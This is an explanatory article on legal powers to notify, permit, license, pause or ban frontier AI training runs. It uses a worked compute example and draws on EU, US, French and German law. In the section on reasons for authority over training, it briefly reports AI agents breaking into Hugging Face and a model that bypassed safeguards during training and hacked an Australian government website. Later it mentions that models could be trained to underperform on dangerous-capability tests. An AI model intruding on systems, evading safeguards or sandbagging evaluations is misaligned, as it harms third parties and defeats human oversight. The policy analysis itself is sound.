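# Legal authority to pause, license or permit frontier AI training

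## Training runs, computing power and the law as it stands

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies build them, and every such model begins with a training run, the continuous computation that sets its parameters. A government can leave companies free to train, ask them to report a run, require a licence before a run begins, order one company to stop, or ban all such runs. Pressure for the stronger measures grew during 2026, after AI systems still in training or testing broke into the computers of outside organisations.

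### How a training run works

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. The biggest models can have a trillion or more parameters, which start out random. Training software feeds in a stretch of text, and the function assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and calculates what small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. It makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of text. After trillions of tokens, the result is a file of numbers that engineers call the model's weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

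Further training usually follows, and some laws count it as part of the same run. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the training software makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The difference matters legally because a model that only predicts text can do little to the outside world. For reinforcement learning, developers often give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and it can use them to reach other people's computers during training.

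The usual legal measure of a training run's size is the number of FLOP it uses. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. A common approximation of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

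### The example run

Suppose a company rents 100,000 AI chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they achieve 40% of that maximum, a figure known as utilisation.

- Speed: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- Time: 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds
- Total: 4 × 10^19 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

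The figures describe a hypothetical run. By the approximation above, this much computation would train a model of one trillion parameters on about 52 trillion tokens. The running total passes 10^26 FLOP on the 29th day. Some legal texts use that number as a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty or power applies. One is the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

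A single chip working at the same rate would need more than 24,000 years, so the work must be spread over a great many chips. Because the chips must repeatedly combine their corrections to the parameters throughout the run, operators pack them into one site or a few, with very fast connections between them. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, network and cooling, the example run needs 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost $432 million.

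In law, the organisation that trains the model is the developer, and the organisation that owns or rents out the data centre is the compute provider. Some companies are both. In the example they are separate, so an authority that wants the run to stop could address an order to either one.

Stopping a training run is technically simple because developers save the model's parameters at intervals, in files called checkpoints, and can resume from the latest one. A pause loses the work done since that checkpoint, and the developer must still pay rent on the idle chips, here $4.8 million a day. The partly trained model also stays on the developer's disks, where staff can still use it or thieves copy it.

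### Training, internal use and release

A law can apply while the chips are training the model in the example run, while the developer uses the model internally, or when the developer releases it to others.

During training, an authority deals with one developer, a few buildings and a planned amount of computation. But nobody can test the finished model yet, and the amount of computation gives only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do.

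Internal use includes safety tests and ordinary work, such as having the model write software, run experiments or help build its successor. The model can be tested at this stage, though outsiders may not get access to it. In Britain the AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines new models by agreement with their developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access before release.

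Whether an order can reverse a model's release depends on whether the developer has published the weights. A developer that keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its servers can withdraw the model the same day. Once the weights are published, as with "open-weight" models, no order can recall the copies. The committee treated this irreversible release and the lack of a power to halt deployment as separate gaps in British safeguards.

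These stages overlap in practice. Developers test checkpoints while a run continues, use models internally before releasing them, and keep training models they already sell. A statute that applies "before release" or "during development" has to define where one stage ends, and a developer can sometimes choose which side of that line to keep its most capable model on.

### Why some want authority over training, and why others do not

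The main evidence for acting before release comes from the incidents of 2026. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report, according to which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Rules that apply only from the day of release would not have covered the internal-only model or the one in training.

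A second reason is that model weights can be stolen. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies them gets the product of a $432 million computation without needing 100,000 chips, and a rule about how the developer may release the model doesn't bind the thief.

A third concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human direction. Much of that work would happen inside a company, long before any product appeared. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called the approach of such systems "a dangerous tipping point" in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street statement from early December 2026.

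The opposing view is that the law should act on release or use. On this view, a company's arithmetic on its own chips injures nobody, and the same model can serve a chemist or a criminal. An official who decides before release can also have the model itself tested, whereas one who must decide before the example run begins has a plan, a FLOP figure and the developer's forecasts. Delay also harms the company and, some fear, the country. President Trump has repeatedly said that he wants the United States to beat China in AI and that regulation could slow things down, as McQue (2026) reported in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*. Even some people who favour strong powers would apply them at the later stage. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants government to be able to halt the *deployment* of catastrophically risky models, according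 to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The Australian intrusion is a direct counterexample to the claim that training injures nobody, which was easier to defend when training meant predicting text. The objection about evidence is harder to answer, at least when it is made against requiring a licence before training starts, because nothing in the application could have shown an official that this particular model would attack that particular website. The objection is weaker against powers that operate during a run, when testers can examine checkpoints. The incidents also don't show that a developer should need permission to start. A legislature could respond to break-ins and theft by requiring developers to isolate models in training and guard their weights, while leaving everyone free to begin.

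### What is in force in December 2026

None of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China requires a licence to begin an AI training run, though for China this conclusion rests on measures from 2023 and is less certain than for the others. In the United States, no federal statute requires such a licence, and the federal government has acted through executive orders, including one from June 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to fine them since 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training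 content among their duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission and manage what the Act calls systemic risks. The United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in November. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and filings for certain services open to the public, and exempt developers that do not offer their models to the public.

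The developer in the example could therefore start without approval from an AI regulator in any of these places. It would still need electricity and a building that complies with planning law, and it might depend on an export licence held by someone else. The US Commerce Department decides which Chinese companies may buy certain advanced chips, and on 16 November it issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, as Lau and colleagues report. Those controls cover access to hardware, and an American developer training in the United States needs no such approval.

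European law comes closest to covering AI models before release, but how far it extends is disputed. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. But one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, suggests that a model used only internally may count as being on the market if it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act doesn't apply to a model just because it stays in-house.

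Enforcement has only just begun. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter summarises an open letter from civil society groups and researchers, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power. In the example, the developer would supply the figure of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

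Britain is still asking companies to cooperate. In his statement, Burnham urged them to be transparent and to work with the AI Security Institute, and promised to seek an international agreement through the G20. He did not name a frontier AI bill. The government does intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under cyber security rules but would not control what is trained in them.

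American state AI laws have so far survived attempts to displace them. In the year to November 2026, those attempts came mainly through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

### What is pending in Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, taking 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Three House races were still open when The Korea Times published *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

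The 120th Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Any bill the current Congress fails to pass in its lame-duck session before then will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The pending bills that bear most directly on frontier AI are the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) is also pending. Four more bills concern chips: the BLADE Act (S. 5252), the MATCH Act (S. 4281 and H.R. 8170), the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) and the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875). Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers are trying to attach parts of them to the annual defence bill. Members have announced other bills for the new Congress, including the Human Control Over AI Act.

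Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Before the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, still hopes to pass the AI bill from the summer that he co-wrote, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed by the same date, but it was still in committee in late November. Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting that bill. She published an outline on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November.

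From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, however, so at least four Republicans would have to join them (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026). President Trump can veto what passes, and before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators, 11 more than the Democrats have, and 290 representatives, about 31 more than they have.

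## Free, notified, generally permitted, licensed and prohibited activity

Whatever Congress or any other legislature decides about frontier AI, its law will leave each training run in one of five legal positions:

- Free: the developer may start without telling anyone.
- Notified: the developer must tell an authority about the run but need not wait for its consent.
- Generally permitted: the law forbids such runs, but an authority has given permission in advance to everyone who meets published conditions, and it takes no decision about individual developers.
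- Licensed: the law forbids such runs unless an authority has decided, on the developer's own application, to allow this one.
- Prohibited: nobody may carry out such a run, apart from any rare exemptions in the law.

Statutes do not use these words consistently. A "registration" may be a form that a computer acknowledges within seconds under one law and a decision that takes months under another. It is safer to ignore the label and ask whether a person may begin the activity without telling anyone, whether they must wait for an answer, who bears the burden of proof, and what the authority must show to stop the activity.

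| Position | Begin without telling anyone? | Wait for an answer? | Burden of proof at the start | What the authority must show to stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | No | The developer has nothing to prove | A breach of some other law, or the grounds for an emergency order |
| Notified | No | No | The developer supplies facts but need not prove that the run is safe | The same as for free activity, unless the statute also makes a missing notice a ground for stopping |
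| Generally permitted | Sometimes; many permits also require a notice | No | The developer must be able to show that it meets the published conditions | That the developer does not meet a condition |
| Licensed | No | Yes | The applicant must show that it qualifies | Before the grant, only that there is no licence; afterwards, a breach or another ground in the statute |
| Prohibited | No one may begin | Only if the law allows exemptions | Anyone who wants an exemption must justify it | Only that the activity falls within the ban |

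The burden of proof decides who loses when there is too little evidence to settle a question, as is usually the case before a training run. On the day before the example run, nobody can prove that the finished model will be safe or that it will be dangerous. The run can therefore go ahead if training is free, but not if training needs a licence and the applicant has to prove that the model will be safe. A legislature can avoid stopping runs for this reason by requiring proof of something a developer can demonstrate in advance, such as that the model will have no route to the open internet during training.

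Under both a notice requirement and a general permit, a developer can start training without an individual decision, but mistakes have different legal consequences. A developer that forgets to send a notice has broken a reporting duty and may have to pay a fine, but its training was lawful. If a developer relies on a general permit without meeting the conditions, it never had permission, and the training was unlawful from the start.

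### The example run on its first day

The developer in the example pays $4.8 million a day to rent its chips, whether or not they are running. Its legal obligations on the first day depend on whether the law treats the training run as free, notified, generally permitted, licensed or prohibited.

If training is a free activity, a developer can start without notifying the government or getting its permission. Other law still applies, so the developer may be liable if the model breaks into someone's computers. The developer might also wait for an official's nominally voluntary approval, but that would not change its legal position.

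If the law requires notification, the developer must send the authority the facts the statute lists, such as the planned FLOP, the site and the start date, and can then start training the same day. The EU has a notification requirement for the most powerful models, since providers must notify the Commission of them but do not have to wait for its consent.

Under a general permit, the developer must check its own arrangements against the published conditions before training starts, and it bears the risk of getting this wrong. Suppose the permit requires developers to keep models off the internet during training, encrypt the weights and keep logs. The developer checks that it meets each condition, files the evidence in case an inspector asks for it, and starts training. If an engineer leaves one internet connection open, the whole run falls outside the permit, even if the model never uses the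 connection.

If training needs a licence, the developer must hold one before training starts and make sure that the run matches it. A developer that has rented chips but is still waiting for its licence must leave them idle or find other work for them. Sixty idle days would cost $288 million, two thirds of the price of the entire run. A careful developer would therefore apply before signing the rental contract, and the licence would then mainly delay the start of training.

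If the law prohibits such runs, the developer may not start one. It can use the chips for work outside the ban, try to pass them on to another customer, or apply for an exemption if one exists. Even an excellent safety plan makes no difference unless it counts toward an exemption.

### What American law counts as a licence

The Administrative Procedure Act governs how US federal agencies make regulations and decide individual cases. Its definition of a "license" lists several things that an agency can grant, among them permits, registrations and exemptions created by statute, and ends with any "other form of permission" (5 U.S.C. § 551(8) (2020)).

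This definition is far broader than the licensed position defined above. It covers individual licences, general permits and exemptions from a ban, so it cannot be used to sort activities among the five positions. It does distinguish activities that need permission from those that do not. A pure notification falls outside the definition because the agency grants nothing. The list includes "registration" but ends with "other form of permission", which suggests that a registration counts only if a person needs it in order to act.

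The breadth of the definition matters when an agency takes a permission away. Section 551(9) defines "licensing" to include refusal, suspension and revocation as well as grant and renewal. If Congress required developers to "register" large training runs and let an agency suspend the registration, a suspension would count as licensing, and the Act's protections for people facing the loss of a licence would apply. Calling the permission a registration would not remove those protections, because Congress would have to change them expressly.

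In American law, someone who wants a licence must generally prove to the agency that they are eligible, according to USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies*, which illustrates the rule with a 1987 dispute between an Arkansas health planning agency and a hospital. A statute can reverse this default. If it said that the agency "shall grant the licence unless it finds an unreasonable risk", the developer would still have to wait for approval, but the agency would have to justify a refusal.

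### Permits as of right and permits as exceptions

Two laws can both forbid training above a certain size without a permit and still mean very different things. German administrative law addresses this with the doctrine of *Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*, or prohibition subject to permission. Schreiber's *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz* examines the doctrine in environmental law, particularly the 1996 European directive on industrial pollution.

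German lawyers distinguish a preventive prohibition from a repressive one. A preventive prohibition forbids people to start a project only until an authority has checked it. The legislature regards the activity as ordinary and often useful. An applicant who satisfies the statute has a right to the permit and can sue for it. Building permits are the textbook case. The Federal Immission Control Act, which covers large industrial plants, likewise requires the authority to grant a permit if the applicant meets the requirements.

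A legislature imposes a repressive prohibition when it judges that an activity is harmful in itself and should normally not happen. The authority may make exceptions, but nobody has a right to one. Under German narcotics law, for example, the federal medicines institute can allow dealings in LSD only exceptionally, for scientific or other purposes in the public interest. A clean record and secure storage do not entitle a chemist to permission.

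Of the five positions, a preventive prohibition creates licensed activity, while a repressive one creates prohibited activity with exemptions. If the developer in the example proved that it had isolated the model, guarded the weights and met every other requirement, a preventive prohibition would entitle it to a licence even if the minister thought the country already had enough large models. Under a repressive prohibition, the minister could refuse an exemption for that reason, provided the statute allowed officials to consider it.

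Nuclear power falls between these models. Germany's Atomic Energy Act listed the conditions for a reactor permit but left officials some discretion to refuse an applicant who met them all, and the Federal Constitutional Court accepted this in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar fast-breeder reactor. The legislature at the time wanted reactors and expected the authorities to permit them, so the activity is best described as licensed, although the applicant's right to a permit was weaker than a builder's. A drafter who treats frontier training like nuclear power would have to decide whether to copy that discretion, because a developer cannot plan a $432 million run if meeting the conditions does not guarantee a permit.

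### General and specific permits

The German doctrine concerns what an applicant can demand, while American scholars have paid more attention to how much work a permit creates. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) distinguishes specific permits from general ones. For a specific permit, an agency gathers facts about one applicant's project, deliberates on them and issues a detailed permit for that applicant alone. For a general permit, the agency defines a broad category of activity, with no applicant before it, and allows those who engage in that activity to rely on the permit.

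*The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* (Legal Planet, 2014) notes that general permits require very little information from applicants and involve little or no public participation. It also describes all permits as allowing businesses to do things that the law would otherwise prohibit. A generally permitted activity is therefore legally different from a free one, although a business may hardly notice the difference day to day. If the agency withdraws a general permit or lets it expire, the prohibition applies again without new legislation.

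Biber and Ruhl present general and specific permits as the ends of a range. In a review of their article, the legal scholarship site Jotwell points out that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses both to control the dredging and filling of American waters. According to the review, Biber and Ruhl think the gap between general and specific permits is usually wider than the gap between either one and the nearest option without a permit. A general permit with hardly any conditions, for instance, is close to an exemption. In AI law, the choice between requiring a permit and not requiring one may therefore matter less than the choice of permit. A general permit that required only basic security would leave the developer in the example almost as free as it is today, whereas a specific permit could involve months of questions about its plans.

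In their original 2014 article, Biber and Ruhl responded to Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who had attacked the permit power as open to abuse. They argued that general permits ease many of his concerns because officials who make no individual decisions have fewer chances to favour one company or extract concessions from another. They did not consider general permits right for everything, and proposed default rules with exceptions. Benn and Fewell (2016), in *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited*, welcomed the move towards general permits in water law but expected individual permits to remain the most effective tool for problems particular to one operation.

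General permits save the most work when thousands of people do similar things. They would save less for frontier training, because only a few companies carry out runs like the one in the example, and an agency could examine each run individually. But the risk of favouritism is greater when a handful of rivals depend on the same officials, and published conditions that apply to all of them would still help reduce that risk.

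### French law on hazardous installations

France applies most of these positions to a single type of equipment, depending on its size. The law on *installations classées pour la protection de l'environnement* covers factories, farms, waste sites and other facilities that may pollute, burn or explode. Its three tiers are declaration, registration and authorisation, and anything below the lowest threshold is unclassified. The main authority is the prefect, who represents the central government in each department.

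A data centre's backup generators, for example, burn fuel oil when the power fails. Under the Direction générale de la prévention des risques' *Nomenclature des installations classées* (2026), their tier depends on the plant's rated thermal input, which is the heat value of the fuel it can burn per second. The operator adds up the inputs of all the engines that can run at the same time. A generator turns only part of this heat into electricity, so the table below assumes an efficiency of 40%.

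| Electrical output of the generators | Thermal input | Tier | When the operator may start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 MW | 0.75 MW | Unclassified (below 1 MW) | At once |
| 4 MW | 10 MW | Declaration, with periodic checks (1 MW to below 20 MW) | 15 days after filing, unless the prefect intervenes |
| 12 MW | 30 MW | Registration (20 MW to below 50 MW) | After the prefect registers the plant |
| 20 MW | 50 MW | Authorisation (50 MW and above) | After the prefect authorises the plant |

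Operators of the smallest plants do not have to notify the prefect. These plants are still subject to departmental health rules and the mayor's ordinary powers, as Service-Public's *Installations classified for environmental protection (ICPE)* explains.

When the operator adds engines and passes 1 MW, it must file a declaration online. It must describe the location, the nature and volume of the activity, the treatment of fumes and waste water, and the arrangements for an accident, and attach scale plans showing the neighbouring buildings. The website issues a proof of filing immediately. Unless the prefect intervenes, the operator may start 15 days later.

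From then on, the operator must comply with the ministry's published general requirements for all plants of that kind, and the prefect can add special ones. An approved inspection body visits within six months of the start and then at least every five years, or every ten if the operator has a certified environmental management system. If the inspectors find a major breach, the operator must send them a timetable for repairs within three months and request a second check within a year of receiving their report. The inspection body informs the prefect if the operator doesn't correct the breach.

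At 20 MW the plant reaches the registration tier, which France created in 2009 because the step from declaration to full authorisation was too large for many ordinary plants. The Bulletin officiel du Développement durable calls it a simplified form of authorisation, intended to halve applicants' waiting time. According to Service-Public, registration is for installations that pose serious dangers which general requirements can, in principle, control. The prefect decides on each plant individually but can rely mainly on standard rules.

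At 50 MW the operator needs an authorisation. The prefect examines the plant and its surroundings before setting conditions for it, and no longer assumes that standard rules will be enough. This is very close to what Biber and Ruhl call a specific permit.

Most installations are in the lowest tier, declaration. The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Bilan année 2024 de l'action de l'inspection des installations classées* (2025) counted 450,000 declared installations in 2024, against 22,920 registered and 18,963 authorised sites. State inspectors made 24,514 visits that year. At that rate they could not visit every declared installation even once a decade, which is one reason France leaves the periodic checks to approved bodies.

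A plant's tier can depend on its fuel and cooling system as well as its size. Generators that burn certain unusual fuels need authorisation from 0.1 MW. A project that falls under several headings must follow the strictest one, and a data centre whose evaporative cooling system gives off 3 MW of heat or more needs registration for that reason alone. If the government lowers a threshold, a plant that was properly declared keeps its acquired rights, according to AIDA, a state-backed database of industrial rules. Operators of existing plants that become subject to declaration for the first time have a year to make themselves known. Copying that rule into AI law would be a mistake, because a 90-day training run that had just begun would finish long before the year ended.

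If generators had to carry the example run's full load of 140 MW, they would need a thermal input of about 350 MW, seven times the threshold for authorisation. French law already regulates computing sites in this way. An inspection report on Géorisques, the state's website on environmental risks, covers a two-building site with computer rooms that falls under the EU's industrial emissions directive because of its combustion activities. The inspectors looked at a fuel tank, the generators and the rooms' protection against explosions. In France, the developer in the example would therefore probably train its model in a building that needed an authorisation, although the training itself would not need one.

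### A registration that the authority can refuse

French registration shows that a procedure's name is a poor guide to how it works. The operator of a 30 MW plant has to wait for the prefect's decision, and the prefect can refuse, so the plant is licensed by the second of the four questions. The penalties are also consistent with this. A company that operates without registration faces a fine of up to €375,000, the same as for operating without authorisation, whereas a company that fails to file a declaration faces a fine of €7,500.

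Conversely, registration amounts to notification with an acknowledgement of receipt if officials must register every complete form and can reject only incomplete ones. The French declaration comes close to this, since the website automatically acknowledges a complete file.

Many statutes fall in between and let the authority refuse only on listed grounds. Suppose an AI law required developers to register training runs above 10^26 FLOP and let an agency reject a registration if the security plan was inadequate. The developer would have to wait while the agency reviewed the plan, so this would be a licensing law. The limited grounds for refusal would give the developer a stronger claim to approval, as under a German preventive prohibition, but the registration would still be a licence rather than a notification.

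### A permit that issues automatically after 30 days

Suppose a developer files an application and may start after 30 days if it has heard nothing. Lawyers call this deemed approval. Whether the rule creates a licence or a notification depends on whether the authority could have refused the application within those 30 days.

An activity is licensed if the authority can refuse it because the application is unpersuasive. The developer needs a favourable outcome, and the authority's silence counts as one. If the authority can only read the file and prepare an inspection, the rule is a notification requirement with a waiting period. No answer from the authority can prevent the developer from starting once that period ends.

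The French declaration is again a borderline case. During the 15 days, the prefect can refer the project for a review of whether it needs an environmental assessment. If it needs one, the operator cannot start until the prefecture gives its authorisation. Most operators of declared plants only have to wait out the 15 days, but a few end up in a licensing procedure. French law also gives effect to silence when a plant closes. If the operator reports that it has cleaned up the site and the prefect does not react for two months, the closure counts as accepted.

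When an authority has too few staff, an ordinary licence makes applicants wait, whereas deemed approval lets some projects go ahead without review. In the example, a developer that filed on the day its rental began would pay $144 million for 30 days of idle chips, while one that filed a month earlier would pay nothing extra. In either case, the authority would have 30 days to understand a run that few people outside the company could assess. If it missed the deadline, it could no longer simply withhold permission and would have to prove a ground for revoking it.

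### Why a pause order is not a sixth position

A pause order is a temporary, binding order to a named developer or compute provider to stop or restrict an activity. The five positions describe the rule for an activity, while a pause order interrupts what one organisation may do under that rule. A pause order therefore does not belong between licensed and prohibited, even though the developer under it may not train. If an authority paused the example run, a rival could continue an identical one. If the rival had to stop as well, the authority would have imposed a moratorium, temporarily moving the activity itself into the prohibited position.

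The same power to suspend an activity can therefore exist under any of the categories that permit it. In France, the prefect can suspend a plant whether its operator declared it, registered it or obtained an authorisation. Normally the prefect first sends a formal notice with a deadline, and the operator can respond. If the operator does not comply by the deadline, the prefect may suspend the plant, impose a fine of up to €45,000 and add up to €4,500 for each day of delay. In an emergency, the prefect can order measures against serious and imminent dangers without waiting for the deadline. A company that ignores a suspension faces a criminal fine of up to €500,000.

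Where training is free, an authority has no licence to suspend, so it needs a separate statutory power to order a pause. A legislature can grant that power without requiring anyone to apply for permission to train. A licensing law does not automatically let officials stop a licensed run at short notice. Whichever category the activity falls into, the law must provide the grounds for an order and the procedure for making it.

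How an order ends can nevertheless change the developer's position. If an order stops the example run for 14 days and then expires, the developer loses $67 million in rent and resumes as before. If the order lasts until the authority is satisfied that the model is safe, the developer must prove that it is and wait for a decision, so it is in effect the only developer that needs a licence.

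## Thresholds that decide which training runs are covered

A law that requires notice, a permit or a licence for large training runs must define which runs are large. Legislators need a measure that developers can calculate before training starts, that rises with the danger of the finished model, and that companies cannot lower by renaming their work or dividing it among subsidiaries. The candidates are the amount of computation, the cost of the run, the size of the company and the results of tests on the model.

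| Measure | Known before the run begins? | Tracks danger? | Hard to fall under by relabelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Yes, from the planned chips and days | Roughly, for general-purpose models | Fairly hard, if the law adds up every stage of training |
| Cost of the run | Yes, at current prices | Less well, because prices change | Easy, unless the law fixes how to value the chips |
| Company size | Yes, from the accounts | Only indirectly | Fairly hard, if the law counts affiliates |
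| Tested capability | No | Best of the four | Easy, if the developer can influence the tests |

The case for computation is largely practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers estimate the figure anyway when they plan a run, and compute providers record chip-hours for billing, so an inspector can compare a developer's claim with its invoices. In the example, the invoices would show 216 million chip-hours but not the chips' utilisation. The inspector would also need the developer's logs, because the same chip-hours would yield 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation but 2.3 × 10^26 at 30%.

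A cost threshold is easier for legislators to understand but also easier for developers to manipulate. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computation cost more than $100 million. The AI Kill Switch Act also contains a cost test. If the developer in the example rented its chips from a sister company at 40 cents an hour instead of $2, the price of the run would fall from $432 million to $86 million without any change to the model. A statute can prevent this by valuing chips at market rates, although those rates also change.

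Regulators can check a company's accounts before a run begins, but can learn little from them about a particular run. A phone manufacturer with very large sales may train nothing larger than a speech recogniser, while a new laboratory with rich investors could train a frontier model before it has sold anything.

Tests of a model's abilities come closest to measuring what the law is concerned with, but they can't decide who may begin training because they can only be run once training is under way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds that evaluators have no standard method and can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and that a developer could train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous skills.

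### The European presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the same threshold in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments.

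A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the market, can try to rebut this presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Under them, the provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, that its model will not match the most advanced models of the time. Safeguards do not count, because a dangerous model remains dangerous even with them. The provider's duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments.

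A model slightly above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP becomes easier to exempt as frontier models advance, because it is compared with the most advanced models. The example run uses 31 times the threshold, and the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds it, so the developer would have little chance of an exemption.

The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, by individual decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* includes the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the amount of computation among the criteria. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert. The Commission has appointed 60 experts to the panel, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists model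 classification among their subjects.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission also treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the model in the example, that would be about 10^26 FLOP, or 30 more days on the same 100,000 chips. A company that fine-tuned the model for a few hours to remove its safeguards would be far below that threshold.

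### The American line at 10^26 and the FRONTIER Act's tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold is fixed, so a developer cannot exempt a model above it by proving that the model is weak, and California cannot cover a model below it because tests show that it is dangerous. The heavier duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

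The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still a bill, starts from the same amount of computation and adds two tiers based on money. In the text introduced in July, both tiers cover the preceding 36 months, include affiliates, and must be recalculated on the first day of each month.

| Tier | Computation | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
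|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Each higher tier carries the duties of those below it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A developer whose only AI expense was the $432 million example run would be in the lowest tier. It would need to spend another $568 million and have some revenue to become "large". To become "very large", it would need to spend more than the cost of 23 such runs.

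Because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests, a laboratory that raised $12 billion from investors, spent it all on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. This is odd for a law about catastrophic risk, since a company without customers may keep its most capable models in-house. Dropping the revenue test for developers with very high spending would fix this.

### When the example run crosses each line

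The chips in the example together perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Dividing a threshold by that speed gives the time the run takes to reach it. The run reaches 10^25 FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

| Running total | Time since the start | Use of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 42 minutes | The Commission's indication that a model is general-purpose |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 7 hours | Some proposals for an international ban |
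| 10^25 FLOP | About 3 days | The EU's presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 29 days | SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act |

The European Commission applies the lowest threshold only to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. It does not apply to a system that only forecasts the weather, however long that system trains.

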